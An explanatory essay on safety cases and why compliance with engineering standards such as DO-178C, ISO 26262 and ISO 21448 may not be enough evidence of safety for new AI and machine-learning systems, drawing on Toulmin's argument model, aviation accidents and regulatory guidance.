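# When compliance with a standard is not enough: backing the evidence in safety cases for new AI systems

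## What is a safety case, and what do its lowest claims rest on?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways or petrochemical installations submit one to a regulator to get a licence, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys. The usual definition comes from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56. The argument and evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment, according to the Ministry's *Safety Case* entry. Researchers now also propose safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on these safety cases, still starts from the Def Stan wording.

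The argument in a safety case has to end at some lowest claim. For conventional equipment, that claim is often that somebody built or tested a part to a published standard, and the reviewer accepts it without asking for further support. With a new AI system, the reviewer has reason to ask whether the standard fits this kind of system, whether following it makes anything safer, and whether the measurements are any good.

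In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to examine their own systems as a whole, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. Even so, the lowest claims in a safety case can rest on compliance.

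Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including the version of the system, who has access to it, which safeguards are running and for how long. The objectives turn "safe enough" into requirements. In an illustrative sketch for a model open to anyone with a free online account, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it; in the sketch, the developer argues that the model crosses none of a list of capability "red lines". The evidence is the observable facts and documents that the lowest claims rest on, such as an evaluation report with its script, or the findings of outside testers. The developer bears the burden of proof,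 since the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise by the arguments.

They hold that the objective of a safety case must be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Their example of a statement about a product is "The system design adheres to safety standards", and a report that developers tested the system with state-of-the-art techniques is a statement about a process. Either can appear lower down as a reason for believing the system is safe enough, but then somebody has to explain why it supports that conclusion.

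### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, and one common notation is Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to lay out an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm, in this case cyberattacks. A claim is a statement that the safety case's author puts forward as true. Claims near the top are vague (the system cannot help cyberattackers), and those near the bottom are specific enough for evidence to settle (the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks). An "argument" in CAE is a single link between a claim and the claims or evidence beneath it, but Buhl and colleagues also use the word for the whole hierarchy of claims.

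The template mainly uses two kinds of link between claims. Decomposition splits a broad claim into claims about its parts. For example, the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because none of the critical ways it might add to such risk is unacceptable. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to check. For example, the system is poor at finding vulnerabilities because it fails a test of finding them.

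The decomposition and the substitution can both go wrong even when every lower claim is true. The list of risks may omit one that matters, or the model may fail the test only because the evaluators ran it badly. Each step therefore needs a side-claim, which states that the step itself is legitimate. The side-claim for the decomposition is that the list is complete, and the one for the substitution is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

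*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives two further examples, with invented details. In one, a developer claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. Three sub-claims support this, about monitoring, revising the safety case and the emergency protocol. The total stays within seven days only if a side-claim also holds, that staff carry out these activities one after another without delay. If a committee takes a long weekend to approve the shutdown, the conclusion can be false even though all three sub-claims are true. In the other example, the developer argues that because no novel attack in the past cost more than $1 billion within seven days of its detection, an AI-enabled attack will not do so either. The side-claim has to justify treating future attacks with AI as similar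 to past attacks without it, and a sceptic would challenge this first.

CAE has three other standard links: attaching evidence to a claim, making a vague claim precise, and calculating or proving a value. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets out all five links and states that its templates often omit the side-claims for brevity, although a developer would have to state and justify them in a real application. A diagram may therefore leave out the claims most open to doubt.

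The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its goals and solutions roughly correspond to CAE's claims and evidence, and it has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Goemans and colleagues preferred CAE because newcomers find its diagrams easier to read.

### A cable and its standard

Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, give a small example in an article for KAN, a German occupational safety body that works on standards. A product is safe because its electrical hazard is under control. The hazard is under control because the power cable is undamaged, and the cable is undamaged because its insulation is adequate. Each reason becomes a new claim that needs its own reason. Some steps hold only under assumptions, such as that the user has experience or that currents stay below a certain level.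 Any claim not broken down further must have evidence, such as documentation or verification results.

*Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also allows the lowest claims to rest on assumptions, which it treats as claims that people take as true without further backing. Either basis is legitimate in principle, but a reviewer needs to know which one a claim rests on.

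Adler and Kläs end their chain of claims at the insulation. A manufacturer could easily add that the insulation is adequate because the cable meets its standard. What would support that claim?

The obvious evidence for a manufacturer's claim that a cable's insulation is adequate is a test certificate. The certificate is good evidence for the compliance claim, which is that the cable meets the requirements of a particular standard. It supports the manufacturer's claim only if cables that pass those tests have adequate insulation in a product like this one, used as its buyers will use it, and the certificate provides no evidence of that.

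The ways in which the line could fail are worth separating. Safety engineers call a specific reason why a claim might be false, or why its evidence might fail to support it, a defeater. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, and the cable can illustrate them:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. An inspector finds bare copper on a cable in service.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. The laboratory tested a sample from another factory.
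- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The certificate is genuine and the laboratory competent, but the tests assume a dry room and the product is a garden pump.

An auditor who checks paperwork has a fair chance of catching the wrong sample. The garden pump is harder to catch because all the paperwork is in order.

### Warrant and backing

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin provided names for what is missing in the garden pump case. His book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) describes how people defend a claim against someone who keeps questioning it, and *Introduction* (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2006) sets out the sequence. The challenger first asks what the claim is based on, and the speaker answers with facts, which Toulmin called data. In the cable case, the data are the test results. The challenger may accept these and still ask how they support the claim. The speaker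 answers with a warrant, a rule that licenses the step from the data to the claim. Here the warrant is that a cable that passes these tests has adequate insulation. The challenger can then ask why anyone should believe the rule, and the speaker's answer is the backing. For household cable, that might be a long record of such cables in use.

Toulmin's scheme also includes a qualifier, such as "presumably", which marks how strongly the warrant supports the claim, and a rebuttal, which gives the circumstances in which the warrant no longer holds. For the pump, "presumably adequate, unless the product stands in water" is a more honest last line than "meets the standard".

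He also stressed that different fields use different kinds of backing. A warrant may rest on a statute, a system of classification, or census figures. This matters for standards because one certificate can support two different claims. If the law permits the sale of any cable that meets the standard, the statute fully backs "compliant, therefore lawful to sell", but it does not back "compliant, therefore safe", which depends on how cables behave. A manufacturer that has established the legal claim can easily assume it has established the safety claim too.

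Safety engineers adopted much of this. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) traces the early work on claims, arguments and evidence to theories of argument like Toulmin's, and Barrett and colleagues call their side-claims "warrant clauses". Toulmin thought of a warrant as permission to draw an inference, whereas Barrett and colleagues write it into the argument as a premise, so that the conclusion follows by deduction. The difference matters little to a reviewer, who can ask for a warrant's backing once it is written down. Toulmin accepted, though, that some warrants have to go unquestioned, or the requests for backing would never end.

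### Standards for products, processes and organisations

A standard is a published set of requirements that someone can check compliance against. What a reviewer can learn about safety from compliance depends on what the requirements apply to.

The cable standard sets requirements for the properties of a product, so the warrant has to support only a small inference, that insulation which withstood a test will also withstand use.

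Other standards govern how people develop a product. Barrett and colleagues cite DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for the electrical and electronic systems of cars. Both set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. An auditor who confirms compliance with such a requirement learns how the developers worked. To conclude that the software is safe, the auditor also needs a warrant that software developed this way rarely contains dangerous faults. That warrant is a claim about the method's track record, which inspecting a single product cannot establish.

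Compliance with a management standard is even less direct evidence that a particular product is safe. The standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, keeps records and reviews its own performance. The same certificate covers everything the organisation makes under that management system, both harmless and dangerous, so it is not by itself a reason to think any particular product is safe.

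The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for military projects, lists nine things for which a safety case should give evidence as a minimum. Separate items on the list include compliance with the applicable laws, standards and policies, putting the safety management system into practice, the competence of key staff, and the validity of the safety requirements. Valid requirements come from a thorough analysis and correspond to the system as the engineers designed and built it. A project may rely on existing data that meet well-known standards and cut back its own analyses and trials, but the procedure envisages a reasoned argument in the safety case to justify doing so. For ordinary defence equipment, the ministry therefore already expects engineers to write down the warrant.

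For new AI systems, the warrant "compliant, therefore safe" needs its own backing, because these systems do not yet have the long record that might back it for cable. Adler and Kläs recommend structured safety arguments when people have too little experience of a technology in safety-critical use. When Barrett and colleagues wrote in early 2025, frontier AI had no counterpart to ISO 26262 or DO-178C, and developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

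*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue of argument types, states the warrant unusually plainly. Its example of a "guideline-based argument" begins with the compliance claim that a system adheres to the developer's own safety framework, a company policy for managing risk. It then adds that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". This generalisation covers every system the company might build, and the example includes no evidence for it.

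The same step can occur much lower in the tree, where it is easier to miss. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues ask developers to support their test results with evidence that they followed best practices when running the evaluation. This is also a compliance claim, though it concerns measurement rather than insulation. If nobody has checked that those practices measure a model's abilities accurately, a low score may be due to flaws in the test as much as to the model's limits.

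## Why can compliance with a standard be enough for a conventional system?

A manufacturer that wants approval for flight software usually shows that it followed DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts this as one way of showing that the software meets its airworthiness rules, as Graydon and Holloway explain in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Car makers use ISO 26262 in a similar way, and IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics in any industry. Without such a standard, each project would have to develop its own argument that its code is safe for passengers. Relying on the standard makes sense if it already contains most of that argument, so that a project only has to supply the evidence.

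### Five principles behind the software standards

The main software standards differ in vocabulary and detail, but in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly find four principles common to them. A fifth governs how thoroughly developers must show that they have met the other four, which is why the set is called "4+1".

| Principle | What the standards typically require | How well they cover it |
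|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements address the software's part in each system hazard | IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 link software requirements to a hazard analysis of the whole system; DO-178C requires software requirements that cover the system's hazard-related ones | Covered, though DO-178C works best here alongside a companion standard, ARP 4754 |
| 2. Detailed requirements keep the intent of the original ones | Traceability from each level of requirements to the next, and validation at each step | Weak on why a detailed requirement preserves the original intent |
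| 3. The software satisfies its requirements | Testing, review and analysis, with a traditional emphasis on testing in DO-178 | Well covered in all three |
| 4. Developers find and deal with hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces | Evidence that development introduced no errors | Weakest, with no explicit hazard analysis of the software design |
| 4+1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Assurance levels, based on the risk reduction needed (IEC 61508), the severity of failure (DO-178B) or also the driver's ability to control the car (ISO 26262) | Common to all, but with different techniques at each level |

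Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the principles with failures. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate, had a fault called key bounce, in which the software read one keystroke as several. A nurse who entered 10 mL an hour could end up setting the pump to 100. Under the first principle, someone has to identify that failure as a hazard and write a requirement against it. A general requirement that the software be correct could easily not cover it.

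The second principle is harder to satisfy than it looks. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The safety requirement was sound: the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, must never deploy in the air. The engineers had turned "on the ground" into conditions that software could check. The spoilers required either more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers required the weight on both gears. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, so only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel skidded over the water without reaching 72 knots. The software therefore held back the spoilers and reversers, exactly as its detailed requirements specified. The pilots could not override it, and the aircraft ran off the runway, killing two people.

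NASA's Mars Polar Lander illustrates the third principle. A software error probably shut down its descent engines too early, and the test programme had not stressed the touchdown sensing enough to expose the error.

A Boeing 777 flying from Perth in 2005 illustrates the fourth. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software correctly ignored it. When the backup also failed, the software started using the first accelerometer again, because a restart had cleared the record of its fault. The pilot had to disengage the autopilot to regain control of the aircraft.

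The last principle determines how much evidence is enough. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one and fails independently of it, so the software needs less evidence than it would without that backup.

Together the principles form an argument that the standards mostly leave unstated. The software's contribution to risk is acceptable if the requirements cover every way the software could contribute to an accident, the detailed design preserves their intent, the code satisfies them, and the design adds no new hazard, all with confidence in proportion to the stakes. The standards cover this argument unevenly, which matters to a reviewer who is told only that a system is compliant. They are strongest on the third principle, that the code satisfies the requirements, but meeting that principle would not have prevented the accident at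 Warsaw.

### The argument inside DO-178C

Holloway and Graydon (2018), NASA researchers working for the FAA, wrote out in full the unstated argument behind DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. In *Explicate ’78*, they present it as an assurance case, which is a safety case generalised to other properties such as correctness. They kept to the standard's wording where they could and avoided guessing at reasons it does not give.

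DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D; Level E has none.

The argument for Level D is the simplest. Its conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two premises support it:

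- The high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements that the aircraft's designers gave to the software. Developers show this by checking that they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to them.
- The finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. Among other things, the developers show that it is robust and runs properly on the target computer.

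A separate argument gives reasons to trust the evidence for both premises. It covers planning, configuration management (tracking versions), quality assurance, checks on the verification itself, and dealings with the certifying authority.

Both premises are about correctness, but the conclusion is about safety. Holloway and Graydon explain that the conclusion depends on a separate safety process, in which a different team has already analysed the hazards of the whole aircraft and written requirements to prevent them. If those requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough. The software developers must also report any requirements they add so that the safety team can assess them.

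The standard therefore depends heavily on work that it does not govern. If the safety team misses a hazard, the developers may build an unsafe function without error. If the team wrongly assigns Level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, the developers can comply by meeting only 26 objectives instead of 71. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work poorly in any field where software developers write their own requirements.

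The researchers also found that often neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why a set of objectives is enough, so they could only write that satisfying them is sufficient. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed (the warrant, in Toulmin's terms). They agreed much less on why the objectives were needed, and less still on why an objective belongs at one level and not another (the backing).

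Holloway and Graydon judge the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but they found the supporting arguments hard to assess without an actual project's documents. They see this as supporting the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products. So even in aviation, compliance means that somebody has examined the specific product's evidence against the standard.

Their work also contributed to a possible alternative to DO-178C, in which developers argue directly that a system has a short list of "overarching properties". An FAA report from July 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, uses these properties for a machine-learning system at the most critical assurance level.

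### Three ways to accept a risk on the railway

European rail law treats compliance as one route among several. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) establishes a common method for assessing the risk of changes to the railway. Whoever proposes a significant change chooses one or more of three ways to show that its risk is acceptable:

- **Code of practice.** The proposer controls the risk by following established rules.
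- **Reference system.** The proposer compares the change with a similar part of the railway.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The proposer works out the risk of this particular change.

A company renewing a level crossing could follow the accepted rules for crossings, or show that the new one is as safe as a similar crossing already in use. If it wanted to replace the barrier with something untried, it would probably have to estimate how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be.

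The regulation's preamble links lighter treatment to codes that are "widely recognised". It also notes that proposers frequently use explicit risk estimation for complex or innovative changes. Although this only describes practice, and the proposer remains responsible for the choice, it suggests that other fields could, as a working rule, rely on compliance where the profession widely recognises the code and the system resembles those the code has already handled. They would estimate the risk directly where the system is new or complicated.

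ERA, the EU's railway agency, describes an assessment body that checks both whether the proposer applied the process correctly and the results. This body must itself be accredited or recognized as competent.

The best reason to give weight to a code's wide recognition is that many engineers have used the code, so its serious flaws have had time to show. The preamble also appeals to experience, stating that all three methods have worked in rail, other kinds of transport and other industries. But recognition reflects what engineers think of a code, which doesn't establish whether the code makes systems safer. Researchers who have looked for evidence on this question in software have found very little.

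### Does anyone know that the standards work?

Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 on how to find out whether software standards work. Their starting point was that people accept software because it conforms to a standard, without knowing whether the standard is effective, and learn afterwards whether the system was safe. This is an unplanned experiment, because nobody carefully collects the data.

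The participants could not agree on what it means for a standard to work. A standard might limit uncertainty about whether software is safe, prevent particular mistakes that caused trouble before, teach developers good habits, or keep incompetent developers out of the business. Or it might work mainly by giving certifiers the power to refuse approval. Several participants thought the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. If they are right, a study of good teams would find no benefit from the standard, even if it kept many bad teams out of the business.

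Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, stated the efficacy claim as a theorem: "if a software conforms to a standard, then it is correct". She did not claim that anyone could prove it. Even a proof would not establish that correct software is safe. In aviation, that depends on the separate safety process.

The case for trusting aviation's standard rests mostly on its record. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reported that, 22 years after that earlier edition was published, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and no investigation had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to software failure. Daniels called this comforting and surprising. He also pointed out that there was no statistical evidence that DO-178B was the cause of this record, and no public figures on how many defects remain in software at each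 level.

One of the few results he could cite came from Andy German, who ran static analysis on the software of a military transport aircraft (examining the code without running it) and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. This does not support the idea that the extra work at Level A produces cleaner code. It does not refute the standard either, since only two objectives separate those levels in the current edition, and an anomaly in the code need not cause a failure.

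Daniels feared that companies trying to save money would drop objectives that seem unnecessary. If nobody knows why the standard works, companies could drop an objective that matters. He proposed an experiment in which teams take existing open-source software, verify it to successive levels, and measure how many defects they find for the effort spent.

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, states that the methods in the DO-178 series "undeniably brought efficient results in terms of safety". Graydon and Holloway find such arguments from history unconvincing. Conformance and safety may occur together because careful developers produce both. Nobody has measured the correlation, and measuring it would be hard because serious failures are rare, the standards have gone through several versions, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others.

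McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, goes further and argues that nobody can feasibly demonstrate a link between standards and accident rates. Testing cannot confirm a rate as low as one unsafe failure in a billion hours, and the result depends on the engineers, their managers and their tools as well as the standard. He would instead test the narrower claim that each higher level in a standard removes more uncertainty than the level below. He suspects that some standards, such as EN 50128 for railway software, would fail this test.

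*On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), a workshop paper based on assessors' experience, offers little hope of determining at delivery whether a product is fit for safe use. Confidentiality agreements kept its examples vague, so outsiders cannot check them. The same secrecy obstructs most studies that might settle the question.

### What a service record can support

A regulator who has watched a system run safely for years has evidence about that system, even if no one can explain why it has been safe. Rushby and colleagues show how such a record could combine with the assurance work that a standard requires.

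They begin with the probability *p* that the software contains no fault of the dangerous kind. If it does contain one, let *q* be the chance that it fails on any given flight. Assuming that flights are independent, the probability of completing *n* flights without a failure is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. If, for illustration, *p* is 99% and *q* is one in 10,000, the chance of no failure is about 99.9% over 1,000 flights and about 99% over 100,000, and it never falls below 99% however long the fleet flies. On this account, the purpose of following a standard is to justify a high value of *p*.

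Certifiers also want protection in case the software does have a fault, and the service record helps provide it. Flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type makes perhaps a hundred million to a billion over its life. Rushby and colleagues answer that the first approval only needs to justify confidence in a small fleet for, say, six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when more aircraft will be flying.

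The theory explains how certification could be reasonable without a controlled trial of the standard, but it does not give the value of *p*. The researchers proposed estimating *p* by asking certifiers or by counting systems that had never failed in service. They acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses, and a count of past systems helps only if the new software resembles them.

Not knowing why DO-178B seems to work may matter little to a regulator approving another conventional airliner. John Rushby, whom Daniels quotes, thinks the standard seems effective because experience shaped its requirements and people apply them diligently, but perhaps also because of the industry's safety culture and conservatism. As long as all of these stay in place, the regulator can rely on the combination without knowing how much each part contributes. Someone who uses the standard in another industry,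 or cuts part of it to save money, changes the combination and so does need to know.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the combination can fail in aviation too. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes how MCAS, an automatic system, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. MCAS had no redundant sensor input, so when the sensor gave false readings, it kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and two aircraft crashed. Boeing's safety analyses had underestimated the risk, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing.

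Whether the crashes break the record that Daniels described depends on which failures are counted. MCAS acted on bad data much as its designers had intended, so someone who counts only software that departs from its requirements might exclude the crashes, though the distinction makes no difference to passengers. The failure lay largely in the hazard analysis and the oversight around the software, which DO-178C assumes are sound.

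The record is also weaker evidence about systems unlike those that produced it. Graydon and Holloway note that a standard might work better for older systems than for new ones with more complex functions or more autonomy. Machine learning is a clear example, because developers train much of a system's behaviour from data and never specify it in detailed requirements that a reviewer could trace.

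## When does compliance with a standard need further evidence?

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually judge this by comparing an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, much of which appears in standards. But HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for its own staff, calls for more than this comparison in "high hazards, complex or novel situations". A new technology may have no relevant good practice. The employer should then follow existing practice where it applies, look for further measures, and compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it.

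Under Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), a company needs "a high degree of certainty" about an offshore installation's risks and how to manage them if it is to decide by good practice alone. As certainty falls, the company should turn to risk assessment, and for novel technology it will probably need to take a precautionary approach.

### Six conditions

No regulator publishes the following list. It is a synthesis of rules from aviation, offshore oil and workplace safety with research on AI. A compliance claim can no longer end the argument if any of these conditions holds:

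- This kind of system has no service record. Under CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions*, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) must write extra requirements if its existing ones are inadequate because a product has "novel or unusual design features". Adler and Kläs, in their KAN article, add that standardised assessment procedures are reaching their limits for autonomous systems.
- The system has hazards that the standard's authors did not consider. The CAA must also act when newly identified hazards, or experience with similar products, show that unsafe conditions may develop.
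- Nobody can fully specify the right behaviour in advance. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, trace much of the difficulty of assuring such systems to this.
- The use is wider than the standard assumed. An unconventional use is another of the CAA's triggers, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, on major hazards, warns that good practice may be too narrow in scope. The indoor cable in a garden pump is a simple case.
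- The system changes after assessment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice.
- The stakes are higher than the standard was calibrated for. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* singles out activities with a risk of disaster, such as petrochemical and nuclear installations. HSE does not mention calibration. That part follows from standards such as DO-178C, which set the amount of evidence by the severity of failure.

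A reviewer can check most of these conditions from documents. For example, the standard's scope describes its assumed use, and the supplier's contract should show who can change the system. Overlooked hazards are harder to find, because the reviewer has to think of hazards that the standard doesn't cover.

When compliance with a standard needs further evidence, the developer still has to comply, but somebody must also assess the risk of the particular system. HSE treats good practice as the minimum, and Oil & Gas UK expects companies to meet it, or provide an equivalent measure, in all circumstances.

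Under Oil & Gas UK's rule, a risk assessment is good enough only if the margin between the estimated risk and the tolerable limit significantly exceeds the uncertainty in the estimate. Its suggested limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. If an engineer estimates 1 in 20,000 but could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk could be 1 in 2,000. The estimate is below the limit, but it does not show that the risk is tolerable.

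### What designers intend and what they can specify

Burton and McDermid define a complex system as one whose behaviour emerges from interactions between its parts, in ways that nobody would predict from knowing the parts and their interactions alone. Component certificates cannot rule out hazards that emerge in this way. For industrial plant, HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in Design* similarly requires designers of a complex or high-hazard facility to consider explicitly the risks of the facility as a whole, even if they follow good practice for each component and system.

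Complexity also produces what Burton and McDermid call a semantic gap, "the gap between intended and specified functionality". The designers' intentions are partly implicit and cover more situations than the written specification. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A person works out the details on the way, but the developers of a driverless car have to leave those decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the context.

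Conventional software can have a semantic gap too, as in the Warsaw accident. The engineers had to define only one event, the aircraft being on the ground. A driverless car has to recognise many things, such as whether someone at the kerb is about to step out, and nobody knows how to define that completely.

Burton and McDermid identify three causes of the gap. The environment may be complex and unpredictable. The system and its interactions with people and other machines may be too. And people increasingly hand over decisions that they used to make using their own understanding of the situation.

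The gap leads to several kinds of uncertainty. Specification uncertainty concerns what counts as acceptably safe behaviour, and technical uncertainty concerns how the system will perform, for instance in new situations. Assurance uncertainty concerns whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid. It includes doubt about the evidence, the reasoning and the top claim, and about whether the argument will still hold as the system and its surroundings change.

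An auditor can establish that a team followed every process in a standard, but most of the assurance uncertainty may remain, because the doubt is about whether those processes were enough. How much remains depends on the task. Burton and McDermid expect less uncertainty from a system that reads traffic signs and warns the driver about the speed limit than from one that recognises pedestrians for automated driving in a city. As complexity grows, following the processes no longer guarantees a convincing argument, so two teams could follow them with equal care and produce arguments of very different strength.

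Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) think in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that better methods can narrow the gaps. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would let engineers assess more rigorously whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. But they expect some assurance uncertainty to remain however good the methods become, so they want developers to be open about how strong their safety claims are.

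### Where machine learning breaks the standards' argument

The 4+1 principles of software safety show which steps of a conventional safety argument are weakened by machine learning. When software must respond to whatever happens on a public road, engineers cannot be confident that they have written a requirement for every hazard.

Developers then have to preserve the intent of the safety requirements in the detailed design. In machine learning, whether they succeed depends largely on the training data. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to justify that their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough to achieve those requirements. Tracing one written requirement to the next, as the older standards expect, does not establish what a model will learn from its examples.

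Conventional standards cover testing software against its requirements better than any other step, but a good test score supports a weaker conclusion for a learned model. Habli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gradually added haze and blur to images, and altered their contrast, to find when each of several image classifiers failed. The classifiers' performance declined at different rates, and which one performed best changed as the haze thickened. A developer who chose the classifier that was most accurate on clear images could therefore have picked the wrong one for foggy roads.

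Developers must also deal with hazards that the design introduces. An example from the same paper is a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The system recommended large changes between consecutive doses 35% of the time, whereas clinicians made them 3% of the time in records of past cases. No engineer had written this behaviour into the design, so inspecting the design documents for errors would probably not have revealed it.

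Conventional standards require more work for more dangerous software, on the assumption that this work increases confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that classical assurance depends on near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which experts consider infeasible for AI. They also hold that testing alone is insufficient. If developers have neither that understanding nor enough tests to replace it, a reviewer has little basis for judging how much confidence the extra work adds.

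### Automated driving and its two standards

The car industry has already had to extend its standards once for this reason. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Engineers model the system, analyse what would happen if a component failed, and eliminate or contain the dangerous failures. If a camera fails, for example, the car might slow down and rely on its radar.

A camera can work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian because the sun is low. No component has failed, so an analysis of component faults may not find the problem. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough, including harm caused by the limits of sensors and machine-learning components. It also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver.

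ISO 21448 calls a circumstance such as low sun a triggering condition. Developers look for these conditions and, for each one they find, change the design or restrict where and when the car may operate. They then argue that any conditions they have not found are unlikely enough to be acceptable.

Burton and McDermid found no guidance in ISO 21448 on deciding what probability is low enough. They also expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system, especially ones that arise from unusual combinations of the surroundings and the car's own state. The standard does not address how to build a car that stays safe in such conditions. It covers only technical performance, although poor decisions by a company or a regulator can also contribute to accidents.

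Even with a numerical target, someone would have to show that the car meets it. Burton and McDermid cite a target of one hazardous event per ten million hours, which is mentioned in EU rules among others. If such events occurred at a constant rate, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without one to be 95% confident of meeting the target. Those hours would also have to represent the roads and weather customers encounter.

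One response is to continue the assessment after the cars are on the road. Under a proposal from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the manufacturer would submit a safety case before launch, and an in-use regulator would then monitor accident rates. If one manufacturer's cars had too many accidents, the regulator could work with that company. If all makes had the same problem, the regulator might conclude that the technical specifications and regulations needed to change. Monitoring would provide some evidence about the efficacy claim, that meeting the standard makes cars safe, but some of that evidence would come only after accidents had happened.

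Standards inevitably lag behind new technology, partly because international committees need time to agree. Burton and McDermid set out three choices for a regulator in the meantime:

- Restrict what the car does, or where it operates, until the existing standards can cover it.
- Let the manufacturer argue that other measures achieve an equivalent level of safety.
- Prohibit the system if the manufacturer can't make that argument.

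Prohibition might admittedly seem draconian. Of the three options, only restricting the system lets the safety case rely mostly on compliance, because it makes the new system more like those the standard was written for.

### A language model has no fixed operating domain

A driverless car at least has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to work, such as motorways in dry weather. Engineers therefore know what their tests should cover, though they may disagree about how well the tests cover it. Burton and McDermid limit their proposals to machine learning used for specific tasks in a well-defined context, because wider uses would raise many more open questions.

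Developers of general-purpose language models rarely specify an intended context. Habli and colleagues think this conflicts with the established principle that safety depends on context. The same paragraph about drug doses might be harmless in a student's revision notes but dangerous on a hospital ward. An applicability claim (that a standard fits this kind of system and use) is hard even to state if nobody has specified the use.

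*A Structured Approach* describes further difficulties. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and its behaviour can vary with the wording of a prompt. Evaluators often have no agreed correct answer to score the model against, so they may argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That comparison can be useful, but the people or the older software may never have been formally certified either.

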